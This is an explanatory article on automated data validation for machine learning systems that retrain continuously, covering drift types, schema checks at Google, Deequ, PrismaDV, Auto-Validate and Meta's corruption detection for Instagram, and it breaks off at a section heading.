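# Automated data validation for machine learning systems that keep learning

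## How continuously learning systems take in data, and why checking it is hard to automate

A machine learning model finds patterns in example data and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Many models are part of continuously learning systems, which repeatedly update them with new data after release. A music service may update its recommender every ten minutes based on what people have just played, and a lender may refit its credit model once a year. Data validation means checking incoming data before a model trains on it or uses it to make predictions.

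Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, a review from Amazon, named the lack of automation as one of the main obstacles to data validation in industry. They wrote that when a system learns autonomously and continuously, it is hard to ensure that accidental or adversarial changes in the data do not shift its performance. They knew of no broadly adopted tool that covered everything worth checking, and expected a common framework or open standard within a few years. That prediction has partly come true. Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026), in *PrismaDV*, report wide industrial use of several validation tools, including Amazon's Deequ. But much of the difficulty lies in accounting for the model or program that will use the data, and these tools mostly examine the data by itself.

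### From a played song to an updated model

*Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes how the streaming service Yandex Music keeps training SONA, its recommendation model, on new data. When a listener plays, skips or likes a track, the app sends the event to a stream processor. The service turns the listener's history into features, the model's inputs: the track, the artist, the share of the track the person heard, and whether a smart speaker played it. SONA uses these to pick what to play next, and the service logs where the history it used ended. The processor groups the listener's events into sessions, holds each session for at least 15 minutes so that late records can arrive, and matches it to the log. This produces a training example whose label, the answer the model should have predicted, is the listener's reaction. A trainer reads the examples from a queue and adjusts the model, and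 the serving machines fetch the new version every ten minutes. The median time from an event to a live model that has learned from it is 45 minutes.

Such a loop usually has a gate, an automatic rule that lets a batch of data or an updated model through, or blocks it. SONA's gates apply to the data. They drop traffic that looks like fraud or bots, very short listening histories, and sessions served by experimental models, whose output would otherwise flow back into the training data. The engineers' account of the loop includes no model validation, meaning a test that each updated model must pass before it replaces the one in use.

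A training example can be faulty even when each field is valid on its own. If the history in the example differs from the history the model had when it made its recommendation, training corrects the model for a situation it never faced. Yandex guards against this by rebuilding each example with the same code that prepares inputs for live predictions.

Continuously learning systems update at very different rates. In periodic retraining, operators collect data for a while, train a new version and swap it in. *AI-BAAM* (2025), on credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, describes a pipeline that retrains on a schedule, for instance annually, or when a monitor detects drift. It deploys the new model only if that model beats the current one on fixed metrics, and at first sends it only a small fraction of live traffic. Google's pipelines have updated much more often. *Production Machine Learning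 Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) examined 3,000 of them over four months and found an average of seven model updates a day, with 1.12% of pipelines producing more than a hundred.

In online updating, training continues between versions. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes ByteDance's system, in which training machines process examples as they arrive and send changed parameters to the live model about once a minute. Because a shopper may buy an item days after seeing it, the system stores the features on disk until the purchase is recorded. Online updating can also be combined with periodic retraining. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes a system that makes small adjustments within the hour, replaces all parameters every hour to stop errors from those adjustments accumulating, and retrains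 fully at intervals of days or weeks to handle larger changes.

In reinforcement learning from users, a score derived from user behaviour rates the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *TAGR* (2026) describes such a system, which Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, runs for live-stream advertising with more than 400 million daily users. A second model, the reward model, estimates the engagement and commercial value of candidates that the recommender proposes. Both models learn from the same stream of user feedback, so a fault in that stream can distort both the recommender and the scores used to judge it. A rising score is then weak evidence that the recommender has improved.

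### Kinds of drift

Write x for the inputs of an example and y for its label. At time t the data follow a joint probability distribution, which splits into two factors:

P_t(x,y) = P_t(x) P_t(y|x)

P_t(x) describes how often each kind of input turns up, and P_t(y|x) how likely each answer is for a given input. Data drift is any change in this joint distribution over time, harmful or not. To say whether it does harm one needs a loss function ℓ, which scores a single prediction, for example 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The risk is the expected loss when examples come from P_t:

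R_t = E[ℓ(f_t(x), y)]

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) define the risk for a model f that stays fixed. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the error rate. In a continuously learning system, the model also needs a time index, f_t. This matters for validation because the risk can rise either when the data changes or when an update makes the model fit the data less well.

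**Covariate shift** is a change in P_t(x) while P_t(y|x) stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that uses socio-economic factors to make predictions about customers, and whose customer base changes. Such a shift can make a model less accurate overall even though the correct answers don't change. Suppose the model errs on 5% of its established kind of customer and 20% of a newer kind. If the newer kind grows from 10% to 50% of customers, the overall error rate rises from 6.5% to 12.5%, although the error rate for each kind stays the same.

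**Label shift** is easier to see when the joint distribution is factored as P_t(y)P_t(x|y), a form that *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) gives alongside the first. The frequency of the labels, P_t(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each label, P_t(x|y), stays the same. For example, at a clinic where 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have both fever and cough, a patient with both symptoms has about a 30% chance of having flu if 5% of all patients have it. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with flu to 30%, that chance rises to about 77%. The best prediction for the same patient therefore changes from no flu to flu, even though the disease presents exactly as before.

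**Concept drift** is a change in P_t(y|x), the relation between inputs and correct outputs. For example, listeners who played a Christmas song to the end in December skip it in January. The song and the listener are the same, so the model cannot distinguish the two months unless the date is a feature. The flu example shows that label shift usually changes P_t(y|x) too, so the categories overlap. Usage also varies. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, which makes it a synonym for data drift.

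**Performance drift** is a change over time in how well the model does its task (R_t). If listeners skip 20% of a recommender's picks in March and 26% in June, its performance has drifted, whatever the cause.

A harmful shift is data drift that raises the model's error by more than a stated tolerance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that warnings should fire only for harmful shifts, so that people don't intervene or retrain unnecessarily. Zhang and colleagues apply the tolerance to the average risk since deployment, which suits slow decline better than sudden faults. If the error rate jumps by 50 percentage points for a day after 99 good days, the average rises by only half a point. Labels are another obstacle because they often arrive late or never. Some monitors don't need labels, but Zhang and colleagues point out that these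 must assume the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which is hard to verify.

### Corruption, natural change and poisoning

These definitions describe what changed but not why. Suppose the logged plays of one song triple overnight. A software error may have recorded each play three times, the song may have featured in a popular film, or someone may have hired a bot farm to push it up the recommendations. A chart of daily plays could look the same in all three cases, but each calls for a different response.

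The software error is accidental corruption, in which a fault in collecting or processing the data makes them inaccurate. Such errors can be mundane and very widespread. Biessmann and colleagues cite a finding that about a fifth of papers in leading genomics journals contain errors that Excel introduced by converting data to the wrong type. The film is natural change, in which the data are accurate but the world has changed. A system that doesn't learn from such data fails to do what its operators built it to do. The bot farm is data poisoning, which means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns.

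Poisoning differs from an attack at prediction time, in which someone crafts an input that a finished model will misjudge. The distinction is less clear in a continuously learning system because its inputs later become training data. If a harmful message gets through a filter and the system records it as acceptable, the next version can learn to accept similar messages.

### What a check can see

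Biessmann and colleagues sort checks by whether they require knowledge of the model. Four kinds use only the data. Correctness checks detect syntax errors, such as text in a column of numbers. Consistency checks detect duplicates and contradictory values, such as a postal code paired with the wrong city. Completeness checks measure the share of missing values, and statistical checks compute quantities such as a column's mean or most common value. Software can run all of these on huge tables, and some, such as comparing a batch with a schema of expected columns and values, are routine.

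People weaken even these checks for practical reasons. Missing values tend to crash pipelines, so engineers often replace them with a valid-looking filler, which then passes the tests for correctness and consistency. Type checks are weakened in a similar way. An engineer on call at night has to restart a halted pipeline, and the harm from stale data is easier to see than the harm from a weaker check. The engineer can clear the error by declaring the column as generic text, because any value can count as text. For this reason, Biessmann and colleagues doubt that automating type checks will ever rid engineers of type errors.

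The other group of checks depends on the model and covers its predictive performance, robustness to corrupted or hostile inputs, fairness, and protection of private data. Ignoring the model leads to both missed faults and false alarms, which are alerts or blocked updates when nothing harmful has happened. Biessmann and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, people get past a filter for adult language by misspelling words and replacing letters with digits. The disguised text is still valid text, so a check on the data alone passes it, but the filter no longer recognises the words. The second involves models trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of many features to exactly zero. If one of those features shifts, a statistical check will report it even though the model's predictions will not change.

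Chen and colleagues use an invented travel company, whose booking records feed several programs, to show how tests can miss harmful data and flag harmless data. Deequ derives the tests from a sample of past bookings. One night a batch passes, but a program that emails discounts crashes because its code assumes that every completed booking has an email address. The next night the tests reject a batch over the location "GER" and a rare guest category, both of which the programs can handle. The engineers let the batch through, and model training crashes because the code divides revenue by its standard deviation, which is zero in this batch, a case the tests did not cover.

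They also measured how often this happens, using 60 data-processing tasks and 1,500 pairs of a task and a corrupted batch. The corruption did not harm the task in 827 pairs, but in the other 673 it caused a crash or broke an assumption the task relied on. Their system, PrismaDV, uses a language model to read a task's code and write tests tailored to it.

| Method | Harmless batches rejected (of 827) | Harmful batches missed (of 673) |
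|---|---|---|
| Deequ, from data alone | 693 | 113 |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 276 | 140 |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 | 305 |

PrismaDV raises far fewer false alarms than Deequ. Access to the code does not fully explain this, because GPT-5, when simply prompted with the code and a data sample, wrote tests that rejected 752 of the harmless batches. PrismaDV still has to trade false alarms against missed harmful batches, and the version with the fewest false alarms let 45% of the harmful batches through. The setting is artificial, since the researchers injected the errors and a language model wrote the tasks. Every batch contained some corruption, so Deequ's 693 rejections are weak evidence of how it treats clean data. The test also covers only obvious or at least definite harms, and not the gradual decline of a model that gets slightly worse with each update without failing any assertion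 in the code.

### The gate's dilemma

These systems keep learning so that they can use new data, but new data can also introduce faults. Automated checks need to stop a broken model from replacing the one in service, without blocking so much that the current model becomes outdated.

Models can make measurably worse predictions when they are updated less often. Liu and colleagues simulated online updating on a public set of advertising clicks and scored the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above an unclicked one. A model that received no updates during the test scored roughly 79.4%, while the average was 79.66% with updates every five hours and 79.80% with updates every half hour. These differences are small, but in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC over batch training by 14 to 18% on each of seven days.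 The company now updates the fast-changing parameters as often as computing resources and reliability allow.

False alarms are also a bigger problem when updates are frequent. If an automated check wrongly blocked 5% of good updates, Google's average of seven updates a day would lead to about one needless stop every three days, which a team can look into. SONA's pace of one update every ten minutes would lead to about seven a day. Human audits are among the most dependable checks, according to Biessmann and colleagues, but they are costly and scale badly. The knowledge they require also tends to be spread across data engineers, model builders and product managers.

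About half of the Google pipelines that Xin and colleagues studied had data and model validation steps that could block deployment. Across all the pipelines, only between a fifth and a quarter of newly trained models were deployed. The data behind deployed models resembled the preceding batch about as much as the data behind undeployed models did (0.109 against 0.099, on a scale where 1 means identical). The size of a shift, at least on this coarse measure, is therefore a poor predictor of whether the resulting model will be fit to use. Changes to the training code did not explain which models were deployed either.

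Testing the updated model instead of the data helps, but the usual test relies on a holdout set, examples kept out of training, and *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) warns that the same corruption has probably reached those as well. Practitioners therefore add other safeguards. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), which draws on interviews with engineers, distinguishes data checks that only flag a problem for review from those that halt the pipeline until someone resolves it. Teams in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) keep an older model ready in case they need to roll back to it. The engineers in *It Comes in Notebooks* consistently say that nothing replaces comparing model variants on live users.

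The fastest loops leave little time for such a comparison. SONA's processor waits at least 15 minutes before it turns a listener's session into a labelled example, but a new version of the model ships every ten minutes. At least one newer version has therefore replaced each update by the time its first labelled outcomes arrive.

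## Google: checking each day's training data against a schema

Many of Google's models retrain every day on data logged the day before. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that checks this data. The paper illustrates the need for it with an example, inspired by a real production outage, in which a small coding error got into the training data and stayed there.

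### How a bug became training data

The pipeline in the example trains and deploys a new model each day. It logs the inputs the live model receives (serving data), adds labels, and uses the result as the next day's training data.

An engineer then reorganises some code in the serving system, expecting no change in behaviour. One of the features is a whole number supplied by another system, and with the new code the call to that system fails for some requests. The feature then takes the error value −1. Nothing crashes, because −1 is a valid whole number. The model continues to make predictions, but they are less accurate for the affected requests.

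The day's logs then become training data. The training code accepts them, again because −1 is a valid number, and the next model learns from examples that lack the feature's real value. If the feature matters, this model also does poorly on the affected requests, and its logs contain more −1s. The cycle repeats until somebody finds the bug. Fixing the bug also causes a shift, because the first model to receive correct values was trained on faulty ones.

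The team that trains a model often doesn't run the systems that supply its features, so it receives a column of numbers with no explanation that −1 means a failed call. Zinkevich and colleagues see little hope of repairing such data automatically. A repair would have to change the training data and the live inputs in the same way, and there is very little time to do this during a live request. Their system instead alerts an engineer, who looks for the bug and fixes the code.

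### Checking a batch and comparing it with the last one

The system relies on a schema, a file that states what the team expects of each feature: its type, its allowed values, how many values it may have in one example, and the minimum share of examples that must include it. Software computes summary statistics for each new batch and compares them with these rules.

Whether this catches the bug depends on how specific the rules are. If the schema requires only that the feature be a whole number, the faulty batch passes. If it also forbids negative numbers, the first faulty batch triggers an alert. But −1 may also have a legitimate use, such as marking new users with no history. In that case, the only sign of trouble is that −1 has become more common.

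For this reason the system also compares successive batches. Google has released its core as open-source software, TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV). In announcing it, TensorFlow (2018), Google's machine learning software project, explained that teams can put limits on drift in the schema alongside the other rules. For a feature with a limited set of values, let p_i be the share of examples with value i in one batch and q_i the share in the next. The system measures drift by the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change in any one value's share:

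d(p,q) = max_i |p_i − q_i|

Suppose the feature counts a user's visits in the past week, and on Tuesday the bug replaces it with −1 in 5% of requests:

| Value | Share on Monday | Share on Tuesday | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.380 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.010 |
| 3 or more | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.005 |

The distance is 0.05. If the team has set a threshold of 0.03, it gets an alert that identifies −1 as the value that changed most. Zinkevich and colleagues chose this measure partly because the threshold is easy to understand. A threshold of 0.03 means that no value's share may change by more than three percentage points. Other measures, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, combine all the changes into one number, and teams found it hard to decide how large that number should be to trigger an alert.

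A significance test would avoid the need to choose such a threshold, but it works badly on very large datasets. The test estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the one observed would be if both batches came from the same distribution. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes significant. Suppose a value's share rises from 50.00% to 50.02% between two days with 100 million examples each. The change is nearly three times its standard error, so a test at the 1% level would raise an alarm.

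The L-infinity distance has weaknesses too. If the bug is still there on Wednesday, Wednesday's data will look like Tuesday's and the distance will be about zero, so the team gets only one alert. If the team dismisses it, the faulty data becomes the standard for later comparisons. A fault that affects only 2% of requests stays below the threshold, even if it affects every user of a particular phone model. A fault that spreads by one percentage point a day also never triggers an alert. A lower threshold would catch more of these faults but would also raise more false alarms over ordinary changes, such as those between weekdays and weekends.

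### Comparing training data with serving data

Training-serving skew is a difference between the data a model learns from and the data it receives in use. Sometimes the same example has different feature values in training and in serving, perhaps because separate programs computed them. The system can detect this by matching training examples to the logged requests they came from and comparing each feature. In other cases the individual values agree but the mix of examples differs. According to TensorFlow's guide to the tool, this commonly happens because a team without enough suitable data may train on data from a different source, or because a faulty sampling step may select an unrepresentative part of the serving data.

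Matching individual examples would not have caught the outage, since the logged request and the training example both contain −1. Comparing the overall distributions could have caught it on the day the bug appeared, when the serving data differed from the data that trained the current model. Once the faulty logs became training data, the two agreed again.

The system also tests the training code by running it for a few steps on random examples that satisfy the schema. This can reveal assumptions that nobody wrote down. For example, the code may take the logarithm of a feature, which works only for positive numbers, while the schema allows any number. A generated zero then exposes the mismatch, and the engineer can fix the code or tighten the schema. This test wouldn't have caught the outage either, because the training code ran on −1 without error.

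### Use at Google in 2019

In 2019, hundreds of product teams at Google were using the system to check several petabytes of data a day. The team that owns a pipeline is responsible for its schema. The software drafts the schema from existing data, and the team edits it and keeps it under version control, as it does with code.

Zinkevich and colleagues studied the alerts from more than 700 pipelines over 30 days. The most common alert, for a column the schema did not list, fired in 10% of the pipelines. Alerts for unknown values in a categorical feature fired in 6%, and alerts for a feature that appeared in too few examples fired in 3%. The researchers counted a problem as fixed if the alert did not fire again in the next two days. By that measure, teams fixed 65% of the problems with unlisted columns, 66% of those with unknown values and 82% of those with features that appeared too rarely.

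These 2019 figures suggest that teams took many alerts seriously, but the figures don't show how often the data was wrong. An alert stops when someone either repairs the data or edits the schema to accept it. Editing the schema is the right response when the team added a column on purpose.

In one month, 6% of the test runs with generated data failed, either because the training code made a wrong assumption about the data or because the schema was too loose.

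### Suggesting rules from past data

A production table can have hundreds of columns, so writing every rule by hand takes a long time. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) introduced Amazon's Deequ, which suggests rules from a sample of existing data. If a column has no missing values in the sample, Deequ suggests that it should never have any. If some values are missing, it estimates the minimum share that should be present. If a column has few distinct values, it suggests accepting only the values already seen. If almost every value is different, it suggests a rule against duplicates, the kind of fault behind Cloudflare's outage in November 2025.

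The researchers tried this on data about 5,180 Twitter users. Deequ derived its rules from a random 10% of the records, and the researchers checked those rules on the other 90%. Most of the rules held, but two failed. One listed ten permitted languages, so it rejected rarer ones such as Turkish and Hungarian. The other required every user to have posted a different number of tweets, which happened to be nearly true in the small sample. In the remaining records, the uniqueness score for that column was only 64%.

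To catch mistakes of the second kind, the researchers trained a small model to predict from a column's name whether its values should be unique. The model estimated a 2% chance for the tweet count, low enough for Deequ to drop the uniqueness rule. But it estimated only a 1% chance for screen names, which were in fact unique, so Deequ also dropped a correct rule.

When the researchers looked into the failed language rule, they found that the column contained both "en-gb" and "en-GB" for British English. A rule can therefore be wrong as written and still reveal a real fault if someone examines the alert. Schelter and colleagues intended the suggested rules as drafts for people to select from and check. TensorFlow's introduction to TFDV likewise strongly advises users to review the inferred schema.

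### Learning patterns for text columns

Without that review, suggested rules can raise many false alarms. Song and He (2021), in *Auto-Validate*, tested TFDV and Deequ on text columns from Microsoft's production data. TFDV's rules raised false alarms on over 90% of the columns, and Deequ's on over 20%. One column contained dates from March 2019, and TFDV inferred that only those dates were valid, so every date in April would trigger an alert. Microsoft processes millions of columns a day, and at that scale false alarms become a serious problem. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, also set out to reduce false alarms.

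Auto-Validate, the method that Song and He propose, learns the format of the text instead of a list of values. For the dates, a suitable pattern is three letters, two digits and four digits, separated by spaces. It is hard to choose how general the pattern should be, because even a fairly simple column of dates and times fits about 3.3 billion patterns, from narrow ones that reject valid data to broad ones that accept almost anything.

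Auto-Validate chooses among them by looking at other columns, about seven million in Microsoft's case. For a candidate pattern h and another column D, it computes the share of values in D that don't match:

I_D(h) = (values in D that do not match h) / (all values in D)

Suppose the original column contains times such as "9:07:45 AM", and h allows only one digit for the hour. Another column may contain both "9:12:03 AM" and "10:02:20 AM". In Song and He's example, 8 of the 12 values in the other column fail to match. A program usually writes one kind of value to a column, so a mixture of matches and failures suggests that the pattern is too narrow. Auto-Validate estimates the false alarm rate by averaging I_D(h) over all columns with at least one match. It then selects the pattern with the lowest estimate, as long as enough columns match it to provide good evidence.

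Real columns often contain a few odd values, such as a marker for missing data. Auto-Validate can tolerate a small share of these and use a significance test to check whether that share has changed. This is reasonable for the columns in the study, which averaged about 9,000 values. A rise from 0.1% to 0.11% would add about one odd value. In a batch of 100 million values, the same rise would add 10,000, and the test would raise an alarm. This problem led Google to use a distance instead.

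Song and He evaluated Auto-Validate on 1,000 Microsoft columns, using the first 10% of the values to learn a rule and the rest to test it. No method could find a useful pattern for 429 of the columns, many of which contained ordinary language such as company names. The best version of Auto-Validate raised no false alarms on 96% of the other 571. Its average recall, the share of wrong data it detected, was 88%.

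However, the recall figure comes from a fairly easy test, because the "wrong" data consisted of entire columns taken from elsewhere, as might happen if a supplier changed the column order. A wrong value in the right format is much harder to catch. For example, the pattern for dates would accept "Mar 99 2019", or a valid date from a different record.

*Auto-Test* (Chen and He, 2025) extends the idea of learning from many tables. It runs statistical tests on large collections of tables to find rules that it can apply to new ones, so experts do not have to write rules for each table.

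### Checks written by language models

Language models can use general knowledge about what a column is likely to mean. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) describes a system that first identifies statistically typical data. A language model then proposes rules, and the system turns them into code that can check the whole table without running the model on each cell.

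The researchers measured how well this found errors in ten datasets, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result. The scores ranged from 0.59 to 1.00, so the system's usefulness as a gate would vary a lot from one table to another. It did better than all eight alternatives on nine datasets, but on hospital data it scored 0.86, while an older method, ED2, scored 0.99.

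PrismaDV, the system that Chen and colleagues built to write checks from the code that uses the data, also did well in a test of individual rules. Each of 63 cases contained a piece of code with a hidden assumption, one dataset that satisfied the assumption and one that violated it:

| Method | Valid datasets rejected (of 63) | Invalid datasets missed (of 63) |
|---|---|---|
| TFDV | 31 | 31 |
| Deequ | 19 | 36 |
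| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 2 | 15 |

Even with access to the code, PrismaDV missed almost a quarter of the violations. TFDV did little better than chance. In the larger test of whole batches, TFDV rejected 475 of the 827 harmless batches and missed 217 of the 673 harmful ones. Both tests used the rules as the software produced them, without the human review that the makers of TFDV and Deequ recommend.

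People can also correct the rules that a language model writes. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) presents a version of PrismaDV that lists its assumptions in plain English, with links to the lines of code behind them. If the system infers that an order can have three statuses, but the business also uses a fourth, "PENDING", an engineer can add it to that assumption and the system will rewrite the check. This is quicker than writing the rule from scratch, but the engineer still has to know that the fourth status exists.

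### Faulty samples and loosened rules

A rule derived from past data will probably allow any fault already in that data, because the data serves as the example of what is normal. Suppose a bug deletes the locations of half the users before anyone runs Deequ. Deequ will then suggest a rule that at least roughly 50% of the values in that column must be present. If someone fixes the bug and it later returns, the data will still pass.

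Even when its language model gets the rule right, PrismaDV can have the same problem, because it discards any rule that the sample data violates. This removes many of the model's mistakes, and Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the code runs correctly on the sample. But in the Google example the code also ran on the faulty data. A language model might infer from such code a rule that a count of visits can't be negative. If the sample contained −1, PrismaDV would delete that rule.

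Good rules can also weaken over time. When TFDV finds an unknown value, it can suggest adding that value to the schema. This is the right change if, say, the company has started to operate in a new country. If the value is an error, adding it still restarts a stopped pipeline quickly, as declaring a column to be text does, but every later batch with that error will then pass.

Chen and colleagues have automated part of this adjustment. Their software looks for cases where a check failed but the task succeeded, treats them as false alarms, and revises the instructions that PrismaDV gives the language model. On new batches of data, this raised the average F1 score from 67.7% with hand-written instructions to 72.8%. The method works well if the record of successes is accurate, but Chen and colleagues note that in machine learning the harm may appear only later, as a gradual decline. In the Google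 example, every training run finished normally. If the record counted those runs as successes, a check that correctly rejected −1 would count as a false alarm, and the software would try to stop PrismaDV from writing checks like it.

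## Instagram: deciding when corrupted data should stop retraining

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* describes a data validation system for machine learning at Meta. Shreya Shankar, a Berkeley researcher then interning at Meta, developed it with Labib Fawaz, Karl Gyllstrom and Aditya Parameswaran, and they tested it on two Instagram pipelines. Meta already checked its data against schemas, as Google does, but many faults still got through. The data also had so many features that some were faulty almost every day, so blocking every faulty batch would have stopped nearly all retraining. The system therefore estimates whether a day's data is faulty enough to make the model worse.

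### Why some features are always faulty

Each of the two pipelines had at least 20,000 features, so even rare bugs would add up. If each of 20,000 features broke for just one day a year, about 55 would be faulty on an average day. Because of staff turnover, the engineers who maintain a model may not know what a particular feature should look like.

Many of these faults do little harm, because the model barely uses the broken feature or gets the same information from another one. Pipelines also differ in how much corruption their models can tolerate.

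Shankar and colleagues count a day's data as corrupted if a model retrained on it performs markedly worse the next day than the recent average. Engineers choose the threshold, such as an accuracy 5% below the average of the past seven days. Under this definition, one broken feature may be enough to make a day's data corrupted, even though hundreds of others might not be.

### How a model trained on faulty data passes its test

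A retraining job at Meta sets aside a small part of the latest data as a holdout set and trains on the rest. The new model replaces the old one if it does well on the holdout set. This check can catch a training run that went wrong, but it is a poor defence against faulty data, because the same fault has probably affected both the training data and the holdout set. Engineers often need more than a couple of hours to find a bug, fix it and release the fix, and by then the pipeline may already have retrained its model.

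In the paper's example, a new release of the Facebook app breaks audio. Features that describe audio, such as whether the sound is muted, become wrong for everyone who has installed the release, and the model that ranks posts in the news feed gets worse. The model then retrains on the wrong values. As in the Google example, performance falls again after the repair, because the corrected data no longer matches what the model was trained on.

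A simpler case with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model predicts the chance that a user will play a video by multiplying the seconds of sound the user heard yesterday by a learned weight. A bug then halves all the recorded times:

| Stage | Recorded seconds | Weight | Predicted chance | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bug | 40 | 0.01 | 40% | 40% |
| Bug appears | 20 | 0.01 | 20% | 40% |
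| Model retrains on faulty data | 20 | 0.02 | 40% | 40% |
| Engineers fix the bug | 40 | 0.02 | 80% | 40% |

Retraining doubles the weight, which makes the predictions correct for as long as the bug lasts. The holdout examples contain the same halved times, so the new model does better on them than the old one and passes the test. Once engineers fix the bug, the new model's predictions are twice as high as they should be. A holdout set from before the bug would expose the problem, but it would also reject a model that had correctly adapted to a real change in what people play.

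### The alerts that engineers silenced

Meta first encouraged engineers to set alerts on completeness, the share of a feature's values that are present. If completeness dropped by more than 30%, the on-call engineer received a notification. According to *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, so many of the alerts were false alarms that engineers silenced them. Some got better results by adjusting the thresholds themselves, but this took months, and the best threshold varied widely between datasets. They eventually gave up on the method.

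Silencing such alerts is risky because missing values sometimes matter. *Zero-Scan Data Quality* (2026) describes an incident in which missing values rose sharply in a store of features about jobs and made a model worse. Staff found the problem by hand three days later. An alert on missing values could have revealed it on the first day if someone was still reading the alerts.

Simple arithmetic explains why checks on single features produce so many false alarms. Suppose a system runs a significance test on each feature every day, comparing the new values with past ones. At the 5% level, a feature that has not changed still has a 5% chance of triggering an alert. With 20,000 independent features, none of which has changed, the expected number of false alarms is:

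20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 a day

On most days the count would fall between about 940 and 1,060. A real fault that added 20 alerts would not stand out from this variation.

Real features are often correlated. For example, data scientists may create separate features for whether a user watched a video for one, two or five seconds. Correlation makes false alarms arrive in bunches, although the average stays at 1,000 a day because each feature still has a 5% chance of triggering one. If the 20,000 features formed 200 groups of 100 identical features, the daily count would typically range from about 400 to 1,600. If all the features always moved together, there would be no alerts on 19 days out of 20 and 20,000 on the other. Real faults also produce bunches, since one bug in a shared source can trigger hundreds of alerts.

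The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the significance level by the number of tests. The threshold for each feature would then be 0.05 / 20,000 = 0.0000025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%. But the tests would miss more real faults, and the correction doesn't solve the problem that led Google to avoid significance tests on very large batches.

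In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) concludes from an experiment with 14 features that the correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the detailed counts in the paper are the same with and without it. The experiment gives better evidence that small batches cause false alarms. With 50 records per batch, the population stability index, a measure of drift popular in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days, although nothing had changed. With 200 records, it raised one on fewer than two days on average.

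Another approach starts from an acceptable rate of false alarms. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes Microsoft software that records statistics such as the number of rows and the share of missing values each time a pipeline runs. It then picks the combination of checks that should catch the most faults without exceeding a target rate of false alarms, for example 0.01%. If 20,000 features were each checked once a day, that rate would mean about two false alarms a day. For a statistic that follows a normal distribution, achieving this rate requires limits about 3.9 standard deviations from the mean. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, guarantees the same rate only when the limits are 100 standard deviations from the mean.

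Tu and colleagues tested the software on 2,000 columns of production data, following each through 60 runs. It outperformed more than 20 alternatives at catching faults without raising false alarms. TFDV and Deequ raised few false alarms in this test but missed many faults. The researchers created the faults artificially, either by injecting common errors or by replacing a column with a similar one.

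### Precision and recall

For a system that issues at most one alert a day, precision is the share of alerts that fall on corrupted days, and recall is the share of corrupted days that get an alert. Let y_t be 1 if day t is corrupted and 0 otherwise, and let a_t be 1 if the system raises an alert that day and 0 otherwise:

precision = Σ y_t a_t / Σ a_t

recall = Σ y_t a_t / Σ y_t

Suppose 10 days out of 60 are corrupted, and the system raises 12 alerts, 6 of them on corrupted days. Its precision is 50% and its recall is 60%. Lowering the threshold might produce 30 alerts that cover 9 of the 10 corrupted days, which would raise recall to 90% but reduce precision to 30%.

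This last figure is the precision at 90% recall, the measure that mattered most at Meta. Engineers there said a system with low recall would be useless, and they stopped paying attention to alerts with low precision. Shankar and colleagues also report average precision, the mean precision over all thresholds, weighted by how much each threshold adds to recall.

### Comparing whole distributions

A system can give each day's data one score instead of raising an alert for each feature. Shankar and colleagues first did this with existing tests. One version compares each feature's distribution with its average over the past seven days, and the day's score is the share of features that differ significantly. If about 5% of features differ by chance every day, a score of 5% is normal, and only an unusually high score triggers an alert.

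The results depend on how the test measures the difference between two distributions. Let F(x) be the share of today's values that are at most x, and G(x) the same share for the past. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the two curves, and the Wasserstein-1 distance is the area between them:

KS = max_x |F(x) − G(x)|

W₁ = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

Suppose 10% of a watch-time feature's values change from 10 seconds to 11. The KS distance is 0.10 and the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.1 seconds. If the same values change from 10 seconds to 100, the KS distance is still 0.10, but the Wasserstein-1 distance is 9 seconds. The KS distance doesn't depend on how far the values move, so it can't distinguish a change in rounding from an error that is much more likely to make a model's predictions worse.

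In early trials at Meta, the KS test raised many false alarms, and Wasserstein-1 did best of the three measures the team tried. The paper gives a different reason from the one above, arguing that if 1% of the values become outliers, the KS distance may be large even though the model hardly suffers. This can't be true of the standard KS distance, because changing 1% of the values moves the curve by at most 0.01. It may be true of Meta's version, which takes the largest difference across 99 percentiles, since a few extreme values can greatly change the highest percentile. But those values would also increase the Wasserstein-1 distance, so the trials are better evidence for Wasserstein-1 than the paper's explanation is.

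A significance test with Wasserstein-1 is also slow, because the software must reshuffle the data many times for each feature to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. Shankar and colleagues consider it impractical for more than about 10,000 features.

### How GATE scores a day

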